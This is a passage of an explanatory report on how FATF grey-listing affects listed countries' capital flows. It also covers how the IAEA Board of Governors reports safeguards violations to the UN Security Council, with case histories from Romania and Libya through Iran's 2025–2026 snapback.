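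The length of the window explains part of that gap. Kida and Paetzold's estimate falls to 4.8 per cent if the window covers one quarter on each side of the announcement, and rises to 8.2 per cent if it covers four. Their sample also consisted almost entirely of emerging economies. Lagarda and Verastegui found larger effects in those economies too, but still only about 2.5 per cent for capital inflows. Differences in how the studies adjusted for world events may also contribute. Kida and Paetzold adjusted for the year and for a set of global indicators, while Lagarda and Verastegui adjusted for each quarter. The FATF listed more than 20 countries in February 2010, when capital flows were still unsettled after the financial crisis, and a yearly adjustment could leave some of that turbulence in the estimated effect of listing.

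Data frequency matters because the fall in inflows may be brief. Kida and Paetzold's charts show inflows dropping sharply at the listing and then rebounding. Annual figures average the drop and the rebound, which may be why Balakina and colleagues found no consistent effect on inflows.

Studies that look only for a jump on the listing date also miss any earlier response by banks and investors, who can read a poor evaluation report more than a year before the FATF lists the country. Kida and Paetzold found that money left a few quarters before the announcement. When Lagarda and Verastegui measured the break at the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, the estimated drop in bank inflows grew from 1.25 to 1.55 points.

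The selection of countries can bias the result the other way. The FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may be leaving them for reasons that no control variable captures. Comparing a country with itself just before and after the listing reduces this problem but does not remove it if the country was already in trouble.

A listing has not always meant the same thing. The dates that Lagarda and Verastegui compiled go back to June 2000, so they include the old list of "non-cooperative" countries. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, found some favourable correlations in the list's later years, such as higher stock market values and fewer bad loans. The researchers suggest that markets reacted better once the FATF, from February 2016, added only countries that had committed to a plan, and once investors had learned to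 expect listed countries to leave the list. They caution that causation and the impact on individual countries need more research.

### Do the banks really react?

The most serious challenge to Morse's theory concerns her estimate of a 15 per cent fall. Because of gaps in the control variables, her regression included only ten of the 47 countries that the FATF listed during the period. Dropping the controls but keeping the same countries gives nearly the same estimate, whereas adding the other listed countries shrinks the fall to less than 3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A method designed for events that occur in different countries at different times also detects no reliable effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid.

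This undermines the 15 per cent figure, but it does not show that listing is harmless. The newer method's margin of error runs from a fall of roughly a third in bank lending to a rise of about a quarter, a range that includes Morse's original estimate. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results in this field depend on the sample and on how researchers define a listing. Their study covers more listed countries with more precise timing and is currently the best evidence that listing reduces inflows, although its data on bank payments is proprietary and ends in 2017.

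Banks' screening practices also give reason to doubt that they follow the FATF closely. Large banks consult dozens of lists, and specialist companies sell them risk profiles of individual customers. Compliance specialists interviewed in 2020 said that the FATF's lists carried little special weight in the software used for these checks, though the interviews were few and nearly all concerned Western institutions. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, publishes a questionnaire for vetting other banks. A version from the early 2020s has 107 questions, none about the FATF's lists.

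Governments may therefore be reacting more to the penalty they expect than to the one they suffer. Fear could explain why listed countries pass laws so quickly even if the average financial loss is small. The list would then work without doing much financial damage, but its effect could weaken over time, since governments that see other listed countries lose little would have less reason to hurry.

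### Laws, supervision and crime

The FATF wants more from states than laws. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, reports that 96 per cent of states comply fully or largely with the requirement to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide 180.6 billion euros from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed that banks and law firms dealt with tax evaders and organised criminals. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. Passing these laws has evidently not produced reliable supervision, even in countries the FATF has never listed.

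According to Lagarda and Verastegui, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2025) argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Lagarda and Verastegui's listing dates give this some support. About 30 countries have been on the FATF's lists more than once, and Panama, the Philippines, Nigeria and Myanmar have been on them three times each. All four countries that the FATF added in 2026 had been on the list before. Kuwait left it in 2015, Papua New Guinea in 2016, and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in 2018.

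Repeat listings show that leaving the list is weak evidence of lasting improvement. They do not prove that the earlier reforms were fake, because the FATF now rates results as well as laws, and a country that got off the list with new legislation could later fail this harder test. No study described here measures whether supervisors in listed countries inspect more banks or find more violations than they would have otherwise.

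There is even less evidence about the effect on crime. Lagarda and Verastegui state that they cannot separate lawful from unlawful money in their data and do not measure money laundering. Zerden notes the same gap in Morse's book, and Morse calls the question crucial for further research. Recorded inflows could fall while laundering increased if criminals moved to cash couriers, informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency. Kida and Paetzold looked for such a shift in the unexplained residual in countries' balance-of-payments accounts. The residual rose slightly when countries were listed, but by far too little to explain the missing inflows.

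Terrorism is easier to count, but the findings conflict. Morse said in her talk that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing went on to have fewer and less deadly attacks, though she would not call the relationship causal. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, which uses doctoral research on attacks, deaths and injuries around the world, found that terrorism was still rising three years after a listing. The result was statistically significant in seven of eight models, but the paper calls it preliminary. The FATF is more likely to list countries that already have a terrorism problem, so rising violence after a listing does not show that the listing failed.

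### Who bears the cost

Grey-listing hurts developing countries most. Lagarda and Verastegui found that bank inflows dropped by 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9 per cent in advanced ones. The effect was also larger in countries that trade more. The size of the penalty therefore depends largely on how much a country needs foreign banks, whereas the villagers Ostrom studied set fines by the seriousness of the offence. Two countries with the same failings can lose very different amounts, and a country that lacks the means to comply may lose more than one that could comply but chooses not to.

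Much of this cost falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Trade, investment and ordinary payments pass through the same banks as criminal money, so any large fall in total flows must include lawful business. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one each, which can charge more. For a time, no bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Migrants' families can also be hurt, because money transfers go through the same checks. Morse stresses that banks have also withdrawn for other reasons, including tighter capital rules after the financial crisis.

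Listing may also affect aid. De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023), cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, found that listed countries received less official development aid and multilateral lending. The evidence is unsettled, because the effect on World Bank aid appears under some statistical methods but not others.

The geography of the list makes these costs politically sensitive. Insight Threat Intelligence counted 12 African countries on the list in June 2025, while only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands came from the Global North. By October 2026 the number of African countries had fallen to four, but most of the jurisdictions still listed are developing countries. Morse reports a related complaint about fairness. A small state such as Fiji might reasonably ask why it should spend scarce money on rules designed by large economies if it has little financial crime.

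According to Morse, the FATF did not fully foresee these effects when it began the present lists in 2010. It has since urged banks to assess individual risks instead of cutting off whole countries, and its 2024 reform gave poor countries lower priority for review. The World Bank, the IMF and other institutions have also become more aware of the problem, and Morse describes efforts to give excluded countries other ways into the financial system. However, the FATF cannot order banks to leave a country or to return to it. Morse compares the banks to the companies that left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and may stay away even if governments lift their sanctions.

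## How does the IAEA decide to report a state to the Security Council?

The FATF judges a country largely by things its government is willing to show, such as laws, prosecutions and staffed offices. The IAEA has to find out whether a government is secretly taking nuclear material for a weapon. Its inspectors count declared material and look for traces of undeclared work. If they find a serious problem, or cannot rule one out, the 35 governments on the Board of Governors can vote to report the state to the UN Security Council. According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), the agency's lawyers dislike the usual term, "referral", because the Board only reports the case and does not hand it over.

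### What inspectors check

The IAEA negotiates safeguards agreements from a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. The state must keep accounts of all its nuclear material in peaceful use, and inspectors compare the accounts with the material present.

For accounting purposes, nuclear sites consist of "material balance areas", such as a reactor or part of a fuel plant. At each stocktaking the operator works out the material unaccounted for (MUF):

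$$\text{MUF} = (B + X - Y) - E$$

Here $B$ is the amount measured at the previous stocktaking, $X$ is what has arrived or been produced since, $Y$ is what has left, and $E$ is the amount measured now. If an area starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60, it should hold 90. If staff measure only 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for.

Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to watch stored material between visits. Some discrepancy is normal in plants that handle powders and liquids, because instruments have errors and material sticks to pipes, so the agency states the accuracy of each figure. Measurement error matters most in large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 0.5 per cent, 40 kilograms, enough for several bombs, could disappear within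 the margin of error.

The accounts cover only what a state has declared. After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and elsewhere in the early 1990s, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to accept. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of specialised equipment, and admit inspectors to more places. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories check for microscopic particles of uranium. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether someone has enriched the uranium, meaning raised its share of uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs.

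If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear work, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. Without the protocol, inspectors have much less basis for ruling out a secret plant.

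### Why eight kilograms sets the timetable

Inspectors cannot be at every site all the time, so the IAEA plans their visits around the "significant quantity", which its 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon.

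| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Metal uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | The same amounts | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

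These times assume that the state already has tested workshops and has built the rest of the bomb. Inspectors should come often enough to discover a theft before the state could finish the conversion. They therefore had to check used reactor fuel about four times a year. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, from the Arms Control Association, explains that the agency could cut this to one inspection a year at an ordinary power reactor if it was sure the country had no secret plant for extracting plutonium.

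The significant quantity is larger than the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. He estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be hard to fund from its already underfunded safeguards budget. The IAEA's figure therefore reflects what governments will pay for as well as the physics of bombs.

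The standard agreement also limits routine inspection. At plants handling plutonium, inspectors may normally spend at most $30\sqrt{E}$ person-days a year, where $E$ is the stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. The limit only doubles when the amount of plutonium quadruples, from 600 person-days at 400 kilograms to 1,200 at 1,600 kilograms.

### From inspector to Security Council

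Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure for dealing with a violation. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and reports it to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. The agency may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

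The order is unusual for graduated sanctions because the report to the Security Council, the world's most powerful political body, comes before the loss of technical assistance. This is partly because the drafters of the 1950s wrote the article mainly for projects in which the agency itself would supply material and equipment, so withdrawing supplies was the obvious penalty. That penalty now matters little to a state with its own nuclear industry. The agency can do little else, since its formal sanctions are "practically" limited to those in the Statute, as Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe in *IAEA safeguards sanctions*.

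Article VI of the IAEA Statute gives each Board member one vote and lets a simple majority of those present and voting decide most questions. The Statute does not require a two-thirds majority for a finding of non-compliance, although some commentators give that as the threshold. It does require a two-thirds majority for the agency's budget, and two thirds of the Board's members must be present for a vote. The Board can add other questions to those that need a two-thirds majority.

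With 24 members present and none abstaining, 13 votes are enough to report a state. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Abstentions do not count, so the simple-majority rule required 14 votes, and a two-thirds rule would have required 18. Russia, China and Niger voted against (The Express Tribune, 2026). Under the FATF's consensus rule, three opponents could have blocked the decision.

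Governors vote on whether a state is in "non-compliance", but the standard agreement does not contain that word, and neither the Board nor the agency's full membership has agreed on a definition. The glossary counts any breach of a safeguards agreement, which would include both a late form and a secret weapons plant. Findlay thinks governments prefer this vagueness because they know a detailed procedure could one day apply to them.

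### When the agency cannot tell

The Board may act when the agency shows that a state has broken its agreement, for example by finding a plant that the state should have declared. Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, it may also act if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. In either case, the Board may send the same reports to the United Nations and take the same measures.

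The diplomats who negotiated the agreement added this ground deliberately. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, uses a review of the negotiations to show that they thought the agency was unlikely ever to prove diversion. Inspectors were more likely to find missing records, a locked building or an explanation that did not fit the samples than a bomb. If the Board needed proof, a state could protect itself by destroying the evidence. Under paragraph 19, the resulting uncertainty can itself justify a report.

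This makes it easier to report an innocent state, which may have lost its records or be unable to reconstruct what an earlier regime did. Paragraph 19 therefore requires the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. In Carlson's view, the Board cannot treat an unexplained purpose as proof of diversion. It needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not, the usual standard in international fact-finding. Carlson considers refusing to cooperate a serious breach in itself, whatever the state may be hiding, so a state that refuses loses much of this protection.

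Giving states time to reassure the Board helps honest ones, but it also gives a guilty one time to move equipment. To limit delay, the Board can use paragraph 18 to demand any action it considers "essential and urgent" for verification. The state must act at once, even if it has begun a formal dispute. Most disputes under the agreement can go to three arbitrators, but disputes over a paragraph 19 finding cannot.

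A finding on either ground does not prove that a state has a weapons programme. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, warns that the lack of an agreed definition encourages people to treat such a finding as proof.

### Special inspections

The agency carries out routine inspections at agreed points in declared facilities. If it considers the information from the state and from these visits inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which can cover other locations. The standard agreement limits this power, because the agency must first consult the state and obtains access to additional locations "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question can go to the Board or to arbitrators, unless the Board declares the matter urgent under paragraph 18.

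The agency first used this power to demand a special inspection over suspected undeclared material in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. The agency has rarely used the power since. Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department until 2005, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open its suspect sites, with a special inspection to follow if it did not. The Board did not do so.

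One likely reason for this reluctance is that a request amounts to a public accusation. If the state refuses, governors must either escalate or show that refusal has no consequences, and they may not have the votes to escalate. In many cases the Additional Protocol also gives inspectors a less confrontational way to get access.

A request for a special inspection can be useful even when the state refuses it. In 1993 the agency suspected North Korea of a violation, but nobody outside the country could see what its government had done with its plutonium. Refusing the inspectors was a violation that the agency could observe, and the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council within weeks.

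### Four states that cooperated

By 2015, Findlay writes, the agency's staff had reported eight states to the Board for violating their safeguards agreements. The Board found six of them in non-compliance (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), but not South Korea or Egypt. The most revealing comparison is between those two states and Romania and Libya, which the Board reported to the Security Council even though they were cooperating.

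In 1992, the government that replaced Romania's communist dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, invited the agency to examine his regime's nuclear activities. Inspectors confirmed that a laboratory had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The amount was one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the government that reported it was not responsible, but the Board still reported the case to the Security Council for its information.

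Libya's violations were far more serious. In December 2003 it admitted to a years-long secret weapons programme, and it gave inspectors more access than its agreements required. In March 2004 the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while commending its cooperation. The Council's president welcomed Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. No sanctions followed, and Libya took a seat on the Council in January 2008.

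South Korea disclosed unreported nuclear experiments in 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers and, in the early 1980s, separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium, seven times the Romanian amount. The government said it had neither known of nor authorised the experiments. The Board called the failure to report them a matter of "serious concern" but adopted no resolution. Instead, the chairman summarised the discussion, noting that the quantities were small and that South Korea had cooperated.

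Egypt's case reached the Board a few months later. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, some uranium metal and thorium, and fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. Its scientists had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories between 1990 and 2003. Egypt blamed confusion about its obligations, and its scientists had published some of the work. Again the Board made no finding, and this time it did not ask for the report to be made public.

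Goldschmidt thinks the Board was wrong not to report South Korea and Egypt. He argues that both plainly broke their agreements over many years, and that South Korea at first took steps that looked like concealment. He also thinks the South Korean decision was partly political. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and reporting it would have been embarrassing when the Board had not yet formally found Iran in non-compliance for much graver violations.

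Carlson defends the outcomes on legal grounds. A failure to declare material creates a presumption that the state may be diverting it, and the state then has to show otherwise. Poor training, misunderstanding or a weak national regulator can be a satisfactory explanation. He finds all three in South Korea and Egypt and attributes their breaches largely to them. A secret enrichment plant would be much harder to explain innocently.

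Carlson's test fits the four cases fairly well. Libya had been trying to build a bomb, and Romania's plutonium came from a secretive regime with suspected weapons ambitions. Goldschmidt himself accepts that there was no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt. But the Board has never adopted the test as a rule, so other governments can attribute its decisions to South Korea's allies as easily as to the evidence. Iran has used the inconsistency in its defence.

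### Must the Board report?

Article XII.C uses "shall" for each step from the inspectors' report to referral to the Security Council. Findlay wrote in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that in theory this makes the process "clear, straightforward, and automatic". When France, Germany, Britain and the United States proposed reporting Iran in September 2026, they called reporting a "mandatory obligation" in a joint statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

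The same statement shows how loosely the Board has applied the obligation to report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, then put off the report at successive meetings for 15 months, hoping that Iran would cooperate. The four governments had supported giving Iran more time. Goldschmidt points out that the Statute sets no deadline, so the Board can accept a duty to report and still decide when to do it. The Board also controls the wording, as the mild report on Libya shows.

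The Board's duty to report a state to the Security Council begins only when it makes a finding of non-compliance. Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make one if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant it, even when the Director General has reported what is legally a violation. Carlson similarly reads the word "may" in paragraph 19 as letting the Board make a finding without proof of diversion, but not as letting it withhold a finding from the Council.

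Mandatory reporting can discourage the Board from finding non-compliance. Governors who want to spare a friendly or cooperative state cannot openly find a violation and choose a light response within the agency. They have to avoid the word "non-compliance", as they did with South Korea, which makes the standard less clear for other states.

Goldschmidt would make reports to the Security Council more routine and less alarming. He proposes that the Board treat every special report by the Director General on a state as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. Minor cases would go to the Council "for information purposes only", as Libya's did. He would apply this retrospectively to South Korea and Egypt. He would also name states with unresolved problems in the agency's annual safeguards report, because naming them has often improved cooperation.

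Goldschmidt doubts that the agency's staff would write fewer special reports if each one amounted to an accusation, as critics might argue, because hiding a problem that later proved serious would ruin the agency's credibility. His proposal would make it harder to claim that a report is not an accusation merely because it omits a particular word. The Board could still decline to make a finding, but it would have to be more open about its reasons.

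Findlay doubts that tighter definitions would settle the marginal cases, and wants the staff and the Board to keep their flexibility. He also approves of the staff's decision in 2003 to stop treating the term "non-compliance" as obligatory, because this leaves the political judgement to governments. The Board can defend flexibility in its response more easily if it judges breaches by a consistent standard, and an information-only report lets it apply that standard without committing to a particular response.

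Goldschmidt also wants the Security Council to decide some consequences in advance. A standing resolution would require any state that the Board found in non-compliance, and that did not cooperate fully, to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. Without such a resolution, the Board's report does not oblige the Council to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a penalty.

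## What happened after North Korea, Syria and Iran were reported?

North Korea, Syria and Iran were resisting the inspectors when the Board reported them, so their cases are a better test of what a report to the Security Council can do than those of Romania and Libya, which were already cooperating. A report might persuade a government to open its sites, or lead the Council to impose penalties severe enough that the government abandons its nuclear programme.

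| Report to the Council | Start of the dispute | Russia and China on the Board | UN sanctions in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 1992 | Russia for, China against | None |
| North Korea, February 2003 | December 2002 | China for, Russia abstained | None until the nuclear test of October 2006 |
| Iran, February 2006 | 2002 | Both for | From December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 2007 | Both against | None |
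| Iran, September 2026 | 2019 | Both against | None by late November 2026 |

Only one of the five reports led to sanctions within a year, and it was the only one that both Russia and China supported. Five reports are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern because either country can veto a Council resolution.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit safeguards inspectors until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. The inspectors checked this by dating the plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays at a known rate into americium-241, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago someone last purified the material. Samples from Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, were evidence of several operations in different years, so North Korea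 had probably made more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs also showed two places nearby that looked like hidden waste stores.

In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both places. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Board reported North Korea to the Council on 1 April. Because the announcement came before the report, the demand for access is the more likely trigger. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but threatened no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, with one day of the notice period left.

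In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods that would have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made. The United States began drafting sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. The Agreed Framework, a deal the two countries made outside the Security Council in October 1994, then stopped plutonium production for eight years. North Korea froze its plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The IAEA Board's report to the Council may have helped by turning a technical dispute into an international crisis, but inspectors never got into the two suspected waste stores.

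The bargain collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The Board reported it again in February, and the Council took no action. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested its first nuclear device. Five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

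The Council imposed no penalty on North Korea for leaving the treaty, and leaving freed it from inspection. A country cannot escape the FATF's lists by leaving, because the FATF also lists non-members. When members can leave a regime, each harsher step risks driving the offender out, and a government close to building a bomb has the most to gain from leaving.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, that it said was a nearly finished secret reactor. Neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA about the building beforehand. American intelligence later concluded that North Korea had helped to build it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Syria denied any secret nuclear work, cleared the site and, apart from one visit in June 2008, kept inspectors away.

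The Board reported Syria in June 2011 by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Council discussed the case in private the following month and adopted nothing. Syria's government had not answered any of the main questions when it fell 13 years later.

Inspectors got their answers after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2026 the new authorities led them to Deir ez-Zor and to a second, undisclosed site (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). According to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the agency confirmed that Assad's government had been building a reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon and had a plant to make its fuel and a place to store the fuel. The Board closed the case by consensus on 9 September 2026, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past* describes applause in the room.

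In its *UK statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), Britain said the case showed that the regime could settle even its oldest disputes "when States engage constructively with the Agency". That is true, but the cooperation came from a change of government, as it had in Romania. The report probably contributed less, though it kept open a formal set of questions, which gave the new authorities a clear way to restore their country's standing. The report cannot have stopped the reactor, which Israel had destroyed almost four years before the Board voted.

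### Iran is reported for the first time

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors then discovered that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for about 18 years. The Board made no finding of non-compliance for three years, while Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and negotiated over a longer-term settlement. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator at the time, later told officials that Iran had kept installing equipment at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan during the talks.

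Iran restarted that plant in August 2005. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China had abstained on the finding but voted for the report. Iran advanced its programme while the Board waited, but waiting also won the support of the two governments most likely to protect Iran in the Council.

Iran responded to the report by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, then imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them several times by 2010. In 2006 Iran was running fewer than 200 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a test cascade. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000.

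The sanctions did not stop the programme, but they may have helped to bring about the nuclear deal of July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it and to accept much closer inspection, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The UN measures had provided legal cover for much harsher American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks. Iran had also elected Rouhani president, and the United States had accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. It is not possible to tell from the record how much each of these contributed to the deal.

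### How snapback reversed the veto

The Western governments that signed the deal worried that Iran might break it after the sanctions were lifted, and that Russia or China would then veto new ones. Russia and China agreed in advance to a procedure, known as "snapback", that would stop them from vetoing the return of sanctions. The procedure was part of Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal and suspended the Council's six earlier resolutions on Iran.

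A state taking part in the deal started the procedure by notifying the Council that it believed Iran had committed a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions came back when the period ended.

A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Normally a single permanent member, such as Russia, can protect an accused state by vetoing sanctions. Snapback reversed this by requiring a resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted. France, Britain or the United States could veto that resolution and bring the sanctions back, and a Russian veto would have had the same effect. Russia and China could therefore prevent snapback only by winning nine votes and persuading all three Western members not to use their vetoes.

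The procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran gave one accuser great power. Britain's representative later said that it required only a notification by a participant, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The accuser did not need a finding by the IAEA or the agreement of other members. All six resolutions returned together, so the procedure did not suit a small breach, and its users had to weigh every violation against the loss of the whole deal.

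The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. China's representative told the Council in 2025 that the American withdrawal had left Iran no choice, and France's said that Iran had chosen to stop complying. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because it was no longer a participant in the deal. France, Germany and Britain still had the right to use snapback but held back for six years after Iran's first breaches.

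### The finding before the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned a long-running dispute over particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared. The resolution accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of repeatedly failing to give credible explanations, according to *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that strongly opposes the Iranian government.

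Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Some Iranian officials have accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack. There are good reasons to doubt that the vote caused the attack, although the timing makes the accusation plausible. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024. US President Donald Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and by his count Israel attacked on the 61st.

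The other cases also suggest that findings and attacks do not depend on each other. Israel bombed Syria's reactor almost four years before any finding. The first finding against Iran came in 2005, nearly twenty years before an air campaign against its nuclear sites. When Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, the Board had not adopted a resolution on Iran since November.

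A finding of non-compliance does not authorise anyone to use force, but a government that has already decided to attack can cite it as independent evidence of danger. Governors who fear this may hesitate to vote for a justified finding. States may also be less willing to tell inspectors where sensitive equipment is, in case the information helps someone choose targets. Iran raised a similar concern in 2026, when it wrote to the agency about protecting confidential data after the United States offered up to 20 million dollars for information on the Iranian programme, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

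The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also ended most of the inspectors' monitoring. Just before the war, Iran had told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the bombing began. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material.

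Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes, so the military attack is the main reason for the initial loss of access. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, and Iran then allowed visits to several undamaged sites. It declared the agreement void after UN sanctions returned and the Board passed another critical resolution in November. Visits to most of the undamaged sites stopped late that year. The renewed sanctions and the resolution probably made matters worse.

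### Sanctions return, but not the machinery

France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in late August 2025, about seven weeks before it was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the agency, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious talks. Iran signed the Cairo agreement less than two weeks after the trigger, which suggests that the threat had some effect. Russia argued that Iran had made serious progress on the conditions. France replied that Iran had still not disclosed the location of its uranium stockpile, which France put at about 450 kilograms.

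On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

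Russia and China do not accept that UN sanctions on Iran have returned. Russia's representative told the Council that there "has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and both governments say the whole UN framework on Iran expired in October. The UN Secretariat disagrees and has restored the list of people and firms under sanctions and the website of the Council committee that oversees the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

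The procedure automatically restored the old prohibitions, but running the sanctions takes new decisions, which Russia and China could block. The sanctions committee works by consensus, and it has not functioned because they refuse to recognise it. In 2026 they also blocked agreement on its regular report. They could not stop the Council from discussing the problem, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In June the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting, where Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions until the committee could work again.

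On 17 September 2026, eight days after the Board's second report on Iran, Russia and China vetoed a United States proposal to renew for one year the panel of experts that would investigate breaches of the sanctions. Eleven Security Council members voted in favour, and the panel's mandate ended later that month. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that the United States then turned to appointing a chair for the committee and updating the sanctions list. Russia had ended a similar panel on North Korea with a veto in 2024.

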